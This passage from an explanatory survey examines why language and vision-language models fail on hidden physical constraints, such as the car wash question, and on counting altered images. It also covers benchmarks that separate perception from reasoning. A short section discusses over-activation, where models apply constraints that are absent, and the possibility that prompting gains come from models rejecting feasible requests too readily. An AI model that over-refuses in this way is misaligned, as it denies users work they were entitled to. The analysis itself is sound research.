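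These numbers suggest that mentions of cars and car washes make "drive" more likely, a short distance makes "walk" more likely, and the model combines these influences without settling whether the car is actually needed. The two opposite errors would then have the same cause. Ignoring physical facts is a weaker explanation, because a model that ignored whether a car was needed would have no reason to recommend driving when only the person had to go.

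The questions may cause some of the over-activation. Raters found the removed versions less natural (about 3.4 on a five-point scale, against 4 for the active versions), and odd wording could push a model towards the cautious answer. The raters also made this error about 10 per cent of the time.

The developers found the same problem in an AI grader. They asked GPT-5.4 to mark a sample of the answers and told it which constraint each scenario was about. It marked as wrong 95 of 96 correct answers to the versions with the constraint removed. When they gave it only the question, the correct answer and the response, its marks agreed with the automatic scoring in all 480 cases.

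### Changing the prompt

If the knowledge is present but has too little influence on the answer, a prompt that draws it out should help. The independent researcher Heejin Jo tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, with 20 trials for each prompt. Without instructions, none of the model's answers was to drive. When Jo had it work through the situation, task, action and result, in that order, before answering, 17 were. All 17 of those responses described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while the three failures described it in terms of the person.

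The repair mostly failed inside a longer prompt. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, added the same four steps to a commercial interview-coaching product's prompt, which was more than 60 lines long, and ran it on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model was right in none of 20 trials with one user profile and in six of 20 with another. The short prompt alone gave 100 correct answers out of 100.

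Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics" for making the model answer before it reasoned. In one response, the model recommended walking, went through the four steps, and then told the user to drive. The explanation is plausible, but Jo did not test the long prompt without those instructions. The second study also lacked a trial with no instructions at all, so the four steps may not have caused the perfect score.

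Wu and colleagues also tried using prompts to help models with their impossible requests. Without those prompts, the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, identified the problem and declined in 54.8 per cent of cases, and eight of the 12 models did so in fewer than 30 per cent. Models did worse when a request contained more irrelevant numbers. The researchers call this salience bias, meaning that conspicuous details lead a model to start calculating before it has checked that the task is possible.

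Wu and colleagues then added a short instruction to check first whether the tools and conditions suited the task. GLM-5.1's success rate rose from 25.9 to 57.4 per cent, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 13.4 to 42.5 per cent. But every request was impossible, so a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. They report no results for similar requests that were possible, so some of the gains may come from models rejecting requests too readily.

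CORE-100's developers checked for this by testing four models with three prompts, which asked for step-by-step thinking, a list of necessary conditions, or a breakdown of the goal. Of the 12 combinations, one improved selectivity by an amount that remained significant after correction for multiple tests, a gain of 0.041 for DeepSeek R1. Asking GPT-5.4 to list conditions barely changed its accuracy on the active half and raised its over-activation by 0.049.

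A fourth prompt, instructing the model to imagine that the most important resource or place was unavailable, did more harm, raising DeepSeek R1's over-activation by 0.31.

HOB shows how an overall score can hide a prompt's failure. Listing conditions raised Llama 4 Scout's overall score from 51.2 to 57.8 per cent, but its accuracy on questions with an active constraint, which the prompt was meant to help with, fell from 66.9 to 57.0 per cent.

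These results don't refute Jo's first study, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 was not among the four models, three of the four already respected active constraints more than 90 per cent of the time, and the prompts were worded differently. The results do mean that success on one question whose right answer is always "drive" is weak evidence of better reasoning.

Another possible fix is to let the model reason for longer. In IBM Think's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think*, the IBM scientist Chris Hay says that the models that fail are typically small or have their "thinking" mode switched off. Opper's results fit this only loosely. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small model, was right ten times out of ten, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro was right four times.

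*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested eight models, including two with and without extended thinking, on 100 short questions in 20 categories. One of the two hardest categories was about implicit physical constraints, such as whether to walk or drive when returning a rental car to an agency across the street. The models averaged 40 per cent on it. The other was about what someone can see from a given position, so a spatial mistake that looks like a failure of sight can also arise in text.

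Extended thinking raised the overall scores of both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by about three percentage points. On questions about everyday physics, it lowered GPT-5.4's score by 26.7 points, but that may be a difference of only four answers out of 15. Each category has five questions, and the total of 300 responses per model implies three runs per question, although the paper states ten. The study also has no human baseline.

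### Whether the question is ambiguous

The question doesn't specify where the car is, so some people blamed it instead of the models. The car might already be at the car wash, or the user might have two cars. Commenters on Hacker News argued that the sensible reply was to ask. Opper's test did not allow that, since the models had to choose between the two answers.

GPT-5.2 recommended driving after one Hacker News user added that the car was at home, but this was a single run. In Jo's first study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still recommended walking in 14 of 20 trials when the prompt stated that the user was at home and her Honda Civic was in the driveway. Uncertainty about the car's location might explain some of the original failures, but not those 14.

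The reasons models give also count against the objection. If models were treating the car as already at the car wash, their answers would probably mention this occasionally, and a few do seem to. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking there and then driving the car through the wash. But most answers were about fuel and the length of the walk, which suggests that the models did not take the car's location into account at all.

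CORE-100 offers a better test, because its raters saw the same wording as the models and largely agreed about what to do. The developers also tried versions that stated the requirement outright, for example that a couch was too heavy to carry. All ten models then chose the right action at least 95 per cent of the time. Llama 4 Scout rose from 80 to 97 per cent, but only to 81 per cent when the added clause was of similar length and did not state the requirement. The models could evidently use the requirement when it was stated, but they often failed to infer it.

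The objection does weaken the human comparison somewhat. People who said walk may have pictured a different situation, and since Rapidata didn't ask for reasons, nobody can tell how many did. It would be wrong to treat all of the remaining 28.5 per cent as failures of common sense.

### Newer models and a famous question

Another IBM scientist, Marina Danilevsky, told IBM Think that the car wash question no longer works as a challenge because "It's been learned." Later polls suggest that many models have not learned it. Opper now runs a site where users can put one question to a panel of models. In Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, an undated poll of 35 models, 22 chose walking and 12 chose driving. In a second Opper poll, of 50 models, walking got 36 of 49 votes. In a third, of 30 models, driving got a bare majority of 15 out of 29.

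The polls used different panels of models, including some, such as GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout, that came out well before the question did. They therefore can't show a trend, or how the latest systems compare with earlier ones. The newest models in the controlled studies are from the first half of 2026. One of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro, did as well as people on CORE-100 but declined only 14.4 per cent of Wu and colleagues' impossible requests. CORE-100 offers the right action as one of two choices, whereas Wu and colleagues' requests ask for a plan, and the model has to notice by itself that no plan will work. A robot that receives an impossible instruction also has to notice this by itself.

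Correct answers to the original question have also become harder to interpret. In one poll at Opper, Perplexity's Sonar Pro correctly recommended taking the car, but its explanation cited the AI car wash test and described how other models fail it.

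## Miscounting altered pictures of familiar things

When a vision-language model answers that a dog in a photograph has four legs, it may have counted them, or it may have recognized a dog and given the usual number. Pictures of ordinary dogs can't show which, because both methods give the right answer. Researchers therefore use counterfactual images, pictures of familiar things altered in one respect, such as a dog with five legs.

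Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, showed such images to five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. The researchers gave chickens a third leg and pumas a fifth, added a stripe to the Adidas logo, and removed single pieces from chessboards. All five models named the subject and counted correctly every time when the pictures were unaltered. Their accuracy averaged 17 per cent on the altered pictures, and only 2 per cent when the task was counting animals' legs. Across all the altered pictures, 76 per cent of their answers were the wrong answer the researchers had predicted.

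More direct questions barely helped. When the researchers asked questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" about the altered pictures, the models were right 25 per cent of the time, half the rate expected from random guessing.

The researchers then removed the backgrounds, and average accuracy rose from 17 to 38 per cent. They concluded that the background prompts the usual answer, which is probably right but only part of the explanation. The predicted wrong answers fell by 40.6 percentage points, while correct answers rose by only 21.1. The other 19.5 points, about half of the drop, went to different wrong answers. Some tasks were also hard for reasons unrelated to expectation, such as counting the lines on a Go board. People working under a time limit scored from about 45 to 96 per cent.

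### CounterCount

Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, tried to separate expectation from difficulty by using mostly small counts and fully visible parts. They had an image generator make a normal picture and then change one count in it, such as giving a giraffe five heads or a car six wheels, while keeping the viewpoint, lighting and background the same. They checked every picture by hand and ended up with 554 pairs covering animals, vehicles, buildings, food, flags and logos. Each question offered four numbers: the true count, the usual count and two others.

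People found the task easy. Twenty-five of them answered each question, and the majority was right for 98.9 per cent of the normal pictures and 97.5 per cent of the altered ones. The comparison slightly favours people, because a majority vote hides individual mistakes. The participants had also passed a trial in which six of the ten pictures were altered, so they knew to expect unusual counts.

The 16 models averaged 91.6 per cent on normal pictures and 49.5 per cent on altered ones, and every model did worse on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on normal pictures (96.9 per cent) but got 47.5 per cent on altered ones. The open model Gemma-4-31B scored highest on altered pictures, with 64.6 per cent. For these results, the models' reasoning modes were switched off.

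Most of the errors were the usual count. Of all answers to altered pictures, 39.1 per cent gave the usual count and 11.4 per cent gave some other wrong number, so the usual count's share of the errors was

$$\frac{39.1}{39.1 + 11.4} = \frac{39.1}{50.5} \approx 77\%.$$

Guessing and ordinary miscounting will sometimes produce the usual count by chance. If such errors fell equally on the three wrong options, the 11.4 points on the other two would imply another 5.7 on the usual count, which leaves about 33 of its 39 points for expectation to explain. When the models had to supply a number themselves, the usual count still made up 74 per cent of errors, so the list of options did not create the effect.

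The errors also varied with the subject. Models gave the usual count 73 per cent of the time for insects and other crawling creatures, compared with 9 per cent for housing. A prior would produce roughly this difference, because insects have six legs while the number of chimneys on a cottage varies. But insects also have more parts to count, and accuracy on altered pictures fell from 69 per cent when the true count was two to 20 per cent when it was seven or more. Removing a part misled the models far more than adding one. They gave the usual count for 64 to 67 per cent of pictures with parts removed and 22 to 36 per cent of those with parts added.

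Alzahrani and colleagues conclude that the models favour what they know over what is in the picture. But a strong pull towards the usual count doesn't show that the model had good evidence and overrode it. For a dog that may have four or five legs, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(4 \mid \text{image})}{P(5 \mid \text{image})} = \frac{P(4)}{P(5)} \times \frac{P(\text{image} \mid 4)}{P(\text{image} \mid 5)}.$$

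The first factor on the right is the prior, and the second is the evidence from the picture. If four-legged dogs are 10,000 times as common as five-legged ones, "five" is the better answer only when the evidence favours it by more than 10,000 to 1. The model can answer "four" because it gives the prior too much weight, or because too little of the evidence reaches the point where it forms its answer. Someone who glimpses a five-legged dog through fog will also say it has four legs, even though their reasoning is sound.

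### Five attempts to change the answer

Alzahrani and colleagues made five changes to find out what produces the usual count. The table gives the average effects on altered pictures, in percentage points.

| Change | Models | Gain in accuracy | Fall in usual counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the subject's name with a general word | 16 | almost none | almost none |
| Blur everything except the counted parts | 16 | 4.3 | 4.8 |
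| Warn that some pictures are altered | 16 | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| Switch on the reasoning mode | 4 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Increase attention to the counted parts | 14 | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The first change made the question less specific, for example by replacing "this parrot" with "this animal". This made almost no difference, so the models must be recognizing the parrot from the picture rather than relying on the word in the question to trigger the usual count. The researchers infer that the knowledge of how many legs a parrot has also comes from the vision side, but this doesn't follow, because the encoder could identify the parrot while the language model supplies the number of legs.

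Blurring all of a bird except its legs tests whether recognition causes the miscount, because the legs stay countable while the bird becomes hard to identify. Counting improves with the blur, which suggests that recognition contributes to the error. The test is weak, though, because a leg is often enough to identify a bird.

The warning told the models that counts might be unrealistic and that they should count only what they could see. It raised their average to 53.8 per cent. People stayed at about 98 per cent, but they had already seen altered pictures in the trial.

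The researchers tested the reasoning mode on four open models, with a single run each, so it is unclear how much it would help the study's two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Earlier results from Vo, Dang and colleagues suggest a limit to how much reasoning helps, since accuracy rose to about 40 per cent with longer reasoning and then declined.

The last change acts inside the model. When a language model produces a word, it draws on earlier words and image patches in proportion to weights called attention, which many separate units, called heads, each compute in their own way. Head by head, the weight on patch $j$ is

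$$A_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}},$$

where $z_j$ is a score that the model computes for the patch. Adding $\log \alpha$ to the scores of the patches that show the legs multiplies their terms by $\alpha$. If those patches had 2 per cent of a head's attention, then with $\alpha = 3$ they would have $0.06 / (0.06 + 0.98)$, or about 5.8 per cent.

Increasing attention to the counted parts was worth trying because Qwen3-VL-8B paid them 35 per cent more attention when it answered correctly than when it was wrong, and Gemma-3-4B paid them 20 per cent more. Increasing attention adds no information to the picture, so if an answer becomes correct, the evidence for it was probably already available. But the average gain of 3.3 points supports this for only a few pictures in every hundred. The researchers also tried 12 settings on each model and kept the best result, which they describe as an upper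 bound, and chance alone would produce some improvement over that many attempts.

They had to mark the legs in each image by hand, which no one can do for the images a robot or car processes while in use. Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, avoided this by using the model's own deeper layers to find the relevant regions and masking the rest. This improved accuracy in four model families without any training.

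Each change in the table recovers about a tenth of the 42-point drop or less. Even if the gains added up fully, they would total 15.7 points, leaving most of the drop. Expectation clearly affects the answers, but none of these changes removes its effect or shows whether the remaining errors come from a strong prior or from weak evidence.

### Looking for the count inside the model

To find out whether the evidence survives, researchers use a linear probe, a very simple classifier that they train on the internal features of a model whose weights they leave unchanged. For a picture with features $h$, the probe picks the count $k$ that gives the largest value of

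$$w_k \cdot h + b_k,$$

where researchers fit the weights $w_k$ and $b_k$ on pictures with known counts. If the probe then gets new pictures right, the features contain the count in an easily readable form. If the model's answer is still wrong, the loss must have happened later.

Vo, Dang and colleagues report that a probe on vision encoders counted legs with 95 per cent accuracy, compared with 2 per cent for the five models. But those models are closed, so the encoders must have come from other systems. A probe trained on edited pictures might also detect traces of the editing instead of the extra leg.

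Pictures without such edits give similar results. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) tested models on very simple questions, such as whether two circles overlap, and found that probes on the encoders of two small open models were much more accurate than the models' own answers.

In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) placed probes after the encoder and after the connector, and compared the probes' results with the model's final answers. When the open model LLaVA-NEXT was shown one to four objects in simple synthetic scenes, a probe recovered the correct count 94 per cent of the time after the encoder and 96 per cent after the connector, but the model's own answers were right 81 per cent of the time. For dog breeds, the three figures were 90, 87 and 31 per cent. The researchers also trained the probes on shuffled labels to check that they weren't just learning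 the task from the training examples.

These models use designs that are several years old, but the results show fairly clearly that the loss occurs in the language model or in the way training joined it to the encoder. For dog breeds, Chandhok and colleagues blame the joint training, because only 0.17 per cent of one model's examples concerned breeds. This explanation does not require the image to conflict with a prior.

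The researchers reach the opposite conclusion about whether one object is above, below or beside another. They call for better encoders because the probes did badly at both earlier points and the model's final answers were better. But the language model receives the picture only through the encoder. If its answers about position beat the probe, and it wasn't guessing from the question, the encoder must have held information that the probe missed. The probe probably missed it because the researchers first averaged the features over the whole picture, which discards much of the information about where things are. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), which probes 14 encoders, warns that a failed probe of its own averaged features does not prove that the information is absent.

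*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens after the encoder. On six visual tasks, such as finding the point in one picture that corresponds to a marked point in another, models often scored no better than chance even though their encoders had suitable features. Probes at every layer of the language model were about as accurate as the encoder, suggesting that the visual information does not degrade much on its way through. Adjusting the prompt helped only somewhat. Fu and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck is the language model's ability to interpret the visual information it receives.

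Other work has found some degradation. In *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025), the information needed to separate objects from their surroundings built up over the first two-thirds of the language model and then fell steeply. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026), which studies comparisons between two images, reports that the point where information is lost differs between tasks, even within one model, and that each point needs its own remedy. So although "the language model ignores the encoder" describes many of these failures, they should not be treated as a single fault with a single remedy.

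### Models that need a word

*VLMs Need Words* (Shahgir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes semantic anchoring as a reason for the gap, meaning that a model turns what is in a picture into a word and continues from the word. This works if a suitable word exists, but otherwise the model still produces a description, often a wrong one, and loses the visual detail.

The researchers tested this by asking a model to match a marked point in one photograph to one of four points in another. Some points had ordinary names, such as a bicycle's pedal, and others did not, such as the joint between two tubes of the frame. With step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3VL-8B matched 65 per cent of the named points correctly and 48 per cent of the unnamed ones. The researchers also compared the model's internal features for the points directly and took the closest match as the answer, which was right for 69 per cent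 of the named points and 62 per cent of the unnamed ones. The features were slightly less informative for unnamed points, but most of the gap arose later in the model's processing.

The effect was larger for invented shapes. The same model matched circles, stars and other common shapes almost perfectly, but scored 57 per cent on random squiggles, and only 38 per cent when asked to reason step by step. Comparing its internal features gave 86 per cent. That comparison used the best-performing layer and shape locations supplied by the researchers, so it shows what the model could have used under favourable conditions.

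The researchers then taught the smaller Qwen3VL-2B a name for each squiggle, using tasks that didn't involve comparing pictures. Its matching accuracy rose from 29 to 86 per cent when the names were ordinary words such as "cup" and "anchor", and to 63 per cent when they were random strings of characters. This is good evidence that having a name for a shape helps the model match it, because the names carried no information about the shapes.

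The same model did not need a word to succeed, though. After direct training on 1,000 pairs of squiggle pictures, it scored 99 per cent on squiggles it had never encountered. It also did well on mazes, which look nothing like squiggles, and improved somewhat at matching faces and points in photographs. This suggests that the failures on these visual tasks share a cause. The reported transfer is all between visual tasks, so it isn't evidence about advice given in text.

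Semantic anchoring may also explain the miscounted legs. Shahgir and colleagues translated a model's internal features for a picture of a five-pointed star into the nearest words, layer by layer. The words were unrelated at first, then became "triangle" and "pointed", then "star", and in the deepest layers "five". That number was correct, but it may have come from the word "star" instead of the points in the picture. If so, a six-pointed star could also produce "five". Names would then help a model match shapes, because a name can stand in for the shape, but lead to errors in counting altered pictures, because the model associates the name with the usual number. They did not test this explanation on pictures with altered counts.

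### Simple pictures with no usual answer

A clash with prior knowledge can't explain errors on pictures that a model has no prior knowledge about. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) compiled 388 questions about such pictures for *BabyVision*. They consulted children's textbooks and visual development tests to decide which skills to cover, then gathered images from the internet and had annotators write a question for each. In a typical question, a model must follow a line through a tangle, find the shape that differs from the rest, or work out how a solid object looks from another side. The questions require little language and no specialist knowledge.

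Adults scored 94.1 per cent. The best of 11 models, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7 per cent, and the runner-up was about 15 points behind. In a pilot study, Gemini also did worse than six-year-olds. The models ran at their highest reasoning settings, so these failures can't be put down to hurried answers. Three of the 22 types of question show how uneven the results were (scores in per cent):

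| | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the matching patterns | 92.7 | 61.4 | 25.7 | 6.7 |
| Find the one that differs | 87.5 | 56.3 | 9.4 | 0.0 |
| Follow connecting lines | 89.5 | 13.2 | 31.6 | 8.8 |

The scores date from January 2026, and newer models may well do better, but the errors still need an explanation. *KidVis* (2026), a separate test of six basic visual abilities, also found significant deficits on tasks with little semantic content.

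Someone who holds the single-cause view could reply that an expectation need not come from training. Vo, Dang and colleagues also made grids in which the number of dots or marks in each cell followed a pattern, except in one cell. The grids were new, so the models can't have known the answers beforehand. The models were right only 22 per cent of the time, and 56 per cent of their wrong answers followed the pattern of the surrounding cells. "Find the one that differs" has a similar structure, and a model could fail it by assuming that every shape is like its neighbours.

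This reply doesn't work for a tangle of lines, where a model has no usual answer to fall back on. Knowing where most of the lines go doesn't help it find where a particular one ends. Chen and colleagues attribute errors in following lines to losing track of a curve where it crosses another. They also gave some of the questions to image and video generators, which answered by drawing on the picture. The generators showed promising gains at following lines and telling similar shapes apart, although they were unreliable overall. That fits the idea that part of the difficulty is putting visual detail into words.

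*Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) reports a similar result for a quite different task, judging how steeply a textured surface slants. Probes on four models found the necessary information in the vision module, and the study places the loss at the connection between that module and the language model. A prior can keep a model from using good visual information, but models also fail to use it in this task, where there is no familiar slant to act as a prior.

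### Comparison with hidden constraints in text

For both the miscounted legs and the car wash answers, only a paired test shows whether the answer depends on the decisive fact. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) makes the same point about optical illusions, where many models keep their answer when someone alters the picture to make the opposite answer correct.

The decisive fact influences answers in both cases, but too little. Wanting to wash the car made models less inclined to walk, but most still did not choose to drive. An extra leg moves some answers away from "four" but not others. The selectivity measure from CORE-100 can be adapted to *CounterCount* by subtracting the share of "usual count" answers on altered pictures from the share on normal ones. This gives $0.916 - 0.391 = 0.525$, between the scores of GPT-5.4 and Llama 4 Scout on the text questions, though the similarity in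 size means little because the models and the number of options differ.

However, some models in Wu and colleagues' study that went along with an impossible request could identify the problem when asked about it separately. Asking directly about the number of legs did not help in the same way. If we classify errors by which facts a system can report, the miscounts are perception failures, even where a probe can find the right count in the encoder. The direction of the errors also differs. Models answering text questions often applied a constraint that was absent, whereas models in *CounterCount* made few errors on normal pictures.

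The best argument for a common cause is that both failures may arise in the language model. If the encoder often captures the count and the language model fails to use it, then the language model produces many of the miscounts as well as the bad advice about inner tubes. But a language model does many things, and two faults in it need not share a mechanism. Research summarized by Shahgir and colleagues found that matched visual and textual tasks can rely on partly different circuits within a model.

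*A Failure of Imagination* (Singh, He and Linzen, 2026) provides further evidence that the two kinds of failure are partly separate. It gave models short programs that draw rectangles and trapeziums and asked how many of each there would be. The vision-language models did well when they received the finished picture. When they received only the program, they did not use something they had learned from training on pictures. They did no better than the text-only models they were built from, and probes found no more visual structure in their internal features.

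Singh and colleagues then reduced this separation by training a model to reproduce, from the program alone, the internal features it would have had if given the picture. This improved its counting from text, even on drawings more complex than those in the training set. Using visual features to train a model can therefore improve its performance on text, but this result concerned geometry, not the tendency to give the usual answer.

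A closer test of a common mechanism would be to find the parts of a model that favour "four" for the five-legged dog, weaken them, and check whether the model becomes more likely to recommend driving to the car wash. Researchers could also run the attention experiment in the other direction, by increasing the weight on the words that state the purpose of the trip. If the same attention heads mattered in both cases, that would be much stronger evidence for a shared cause than the resemblance between the errors.

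## Experiments that repair sight or reasoning separately

A model's miscounts and its bad advice may both arise in its language model, but researchers have not settled whether the two have the same cause by looking inside the model. They can also test this by repairing one ability at a time. They can give the model a better description of a picture, leave its reasoning unchanged, and see which wrong answers become right. They can then give the model's own description of the picture to a better reasoner.

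Suppose a model looks at a photograph of a bus timetable and recommends a bus that has already left. If it picks the right bus when given an accurate transcript of the timetable, it had probably misread the photograph. If its own transcript was accurate and a better reasoner finds the right bus from it, the model read the timetable correctly but reasoned incorrectly from it.

Experiments that repair sight or reasoning separately test the separate-causes view better than the single-cause view. Researchers usually take the better description or reasoning from a stronger model, which should have less of any weakness the two kinds of error might share.

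### Describing the pictures first

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, tried this on abstract puzzles that require almost no knowledge of the world. The best-known puzzles of this type come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. AI companies often cite ARC scores as evidence of reasoning ability. Wang and colleagues suspected that models failed mostly because they misread the grids.

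The researchers used three sets of puzzles. Mini-ARC has smaller grids and simpler rules than ARC. In Bongard-LOGO, the solver sees some line drawings that share a concept and others that lack it, and must decide which group a new drawing belongs to. In ACRE, the solver sees objects next to a board that lights up or stays dark, and must predict what the board will do with a new combination of objects.

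In the ordinary test, the model received all of a puzzle's pictures and answered. In the two-stage version, it first described each picture separately, so no description could reveal a pattern across several pictures. It then solved the puzzle using both the pictures and the descriptions. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 8 to 20 per cent on Mini-ARC and from 62 to 73 per cent on Bongard-LOGO. On ACRE, the much weaker open model LLaVA-1.5 improved from 22 to 34.5 per cent.

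Wang and colleagues then kept LLaVA-1.5 as the reasoner on ACRE but had GPT-4o write the descriptions. The success rate jumped to 82.5 per cent, compared with 93 per cent for GPT-4o on its own. Better descriptions had closed

$$\frac{82.5 - 22}{93 - 22} \approx 85\%$$

of the gap between the two models. This is strong evidence that, on ACRE at least, the weaker model could reason well enough once it had the facts.

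The researchers also read the models' reasoning on 50 or 100 puzzles from each set and assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong. The table shows their total counts for the tests in which the models wrote their own descriptions.

| | Perception errors | Reasoning errors | Perception share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC, pictures only | 39 | 5 | 89% |
| Mini-ARC, with descriptions | 24 | 13 | 65% |
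| Bongard-LOGO, pictures only | 32 | 6 | 84% |
| Bongard-LOGO, with descriptions | 13 | 14 | 48% |
| ACRE, pictures only | 32 | 6 | 84% |
| ACRE, with descriptions | 25 | 7 | 78% |

Assigning errors to the earliest faulty step makes perception look more important than it is. When a model misreads a grid, it is unclear whether it would have found the rule had it read the grid correctly. On Mini-ARC, the descriptions removed 15 perception errors, but eight more reasoning errors appeared, so the model solved only seven more puzzles. The 89 per cent is the share of failures in which perception went wrong first, and better perception alone would fix a smaller share.

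Wang and colleagues go too far in claiming that any gain from a model's own descriptions must come from better perception, on the grounds that the descriptions do not make the rule easier to find. Their prompts told the model to note objects, colours and shapes, which are the features the rules use, and writing descriptions also lets a model do more processing before it answers.

### The same puzzles as text and as pictures

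Researchers can also remove the picture from these puzzles, because a grid of ten colours can be written as rows of digits. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, using ConceptARC, a set of 480 fairly easy puzzles built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". They tested three leading models of the time on both the picture and digit versions, and also let the models write and run Python programs. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved.

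| | Text | Picture | Picture, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 5.2 | 6.9 |

People solved 73 per cent of the tasks from the pictures. The models often got even the grid size wrong. When they could use Python, they compensated with image-processing software, which helped o3 most.

The 70-point gap for o3 overstates how little the models saw. In both the text and picture versions, they had to give their answers as rows of digits, and a single wrong cell made an answer wrong. A model working from text could copy the unchanged parts of the grid, but a model working from a picture had to convert every cell. Beger and colleagues also asked for the rule in words. In many cases where the answer grid was wrong, the model still gave the right rule from the picture, so it had seen enough to find the rule but not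 enough to apply it exactly.

The rules also show that the text scores overstate the models' ability. In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, then by the number standing for their colour, and remove the first two. This worked for all the examples, but the numbers were arbitrary labels, and the rule gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

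Newer models have nearly mastered the original ARC puzzles (now called ARC-AGI-1). The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported 97.5 per cent for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and has verified 98 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to Beger and colleagues, however, nearly all ARC tests present the grids as text. The high scores show that current models can do the reasoning, which partly confirms Wang and colleagues' suspicion, but they don't show that the models can read the same grids from a picture. The 70-point gap was measured on 2025 models and may well have narrowed since.

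Smaller models still have trouble when puzzles are presented without images. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles based on the ConceptARC concepts and gave them to open models as text. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63 per cent of the test grids right, but every model solved all ten test grids for fewer than 24 per cent of the puzzles. Qwen3.5-27B scored 83 per cent on puzzles about the centre of a grid but 33 per cent on puzzles about counting, so it finds counting hard even without an image to interpret.

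Text still requires some perceptual work. To find a square in rows of digits, a model has to notice that certain digits line up across rows. Wang and colleagues point out that people find the puzzles far harder in this form. Some of the counting errors in text may therefore be more like misreading a picture than failing to draw an inference.

### PARA: both repairs on the same errors

*Perception or Reasoning?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies both repairs to the same errors. Its method, Perception and Reasoning Attribution (PARA), starts with the questions a target model answered wrongly and uses two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Luna, as references.

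In the perception test, a reference model that hasn't seen the question describes the image in as much detail as possible. The target model then answers from the description alone, and again from the image and the description together. If either answer is right, the error counts as one that better visual information would correct.

In the reasoning test, the target model writes the description, also without seeing the question, and a reference model answers from it. The error counts as one that a better reasoner would correct if the reference model answers correctly both from the description and from the image itself.

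In one example, Qwen3-VL-4B had to find real GDP at the short-run equilibrium on an economics graph. It correctly explained that the equilibrium is where the demand and supply curves cross, but it misread the value at that point as 500. When given GPT-5.6 Luna's description of the graph, it gave the right answer, 400.

Let $F$ be the set of the target model's errors on a benchmark, $P$ the errors that better visual information corrects, and $R$ the errors that a better reasoner corrects. An error belongs to $P$ or $R$ if the repair works with at least one of the two reference models. The two measures are then

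$$\text{perceptual headroom} = \frac{|P|}{|F|}, \qquad \text{reasoning headroom} = \frac{|R|}{|F|}.$$

The reasoning test works only if a model's description contains what the model saw. To check this, Yang and colleagues had each target model answer questions from the image and then from its own description. Across four models and 17 benchmarks, the two scores were closely related ($R^2 = 0.97$), and the models scored between 0.1 and 3.4 percentage points lower on average when they used the description.

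This is reassuring about overall scores but less so about individual errors. A benchmark that is easy from images will usually be easy from descriptions too, which alone produces a high correlation. Headroom concerns only the questions a model got wrong. If the model saw a decisive detail but left it out of its description, the reference model would fail too, and PARA would miss a reasoning error.

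The table shows results for MME, a broad collection of visual tasks, and MathVista, a set of math problems about charts and diagrams. The figures are percentages of each model's errors. The last column is derived here from other ratios reported in the study.

| | Better visual information corrects | Better reasoning corrects | Neither corrects (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MME** | | | |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 55 | 70 | 26 |
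| Qwen3-VL-4B | 38 | 47 | 44 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55 | 53 | 37 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 79 | 51 | 19 |
| **MathVista** | | | |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 24 | 9 | 74 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 15 | 6 | 82 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 22 | 8 | 76 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 18 | 9 | 80 |

On MME, better reasoning corrected more of the Qwen models' errors, while better visual information corrected far more of Gemma's. A benchmark's name therefore doesn't show what limits a particular model. On MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning, better visual information corrected more errors than better reasoning did for all four models. Yang and colleagues conclude that failures on a reasoning benchmark may not be mainly due to poor reasoning. But that comparison covers at most about a quarter of the MathVista errors, because neither repair corrected the rest.

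The design also favours perception somewhat. With two reference models and two ways of using each description, the perception test gives the target model four chances to correct an error, while the reasoning test gives it two. A model that guessed independently among four options would be right at least once in four attempts 68 per cent of the time. The samples are small too, at 200 questions from each benchmark. A model that gets 80 per cent right makes only 40 errors, so Qwen3-VL-4B's nine-point difference on MME would then amount to about four questions.

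### Why the two shares are not a division

Suppose a model makes 100 errors. Better visual information corrects 60 of them and better reasoning corrects 40. It is tempting to conclude that the model has 60 perception errors and 40 reasoning errors. But suppose that 25 of the errors yield to either repair, and so appear in both totals. The number that yield to at least one repair is

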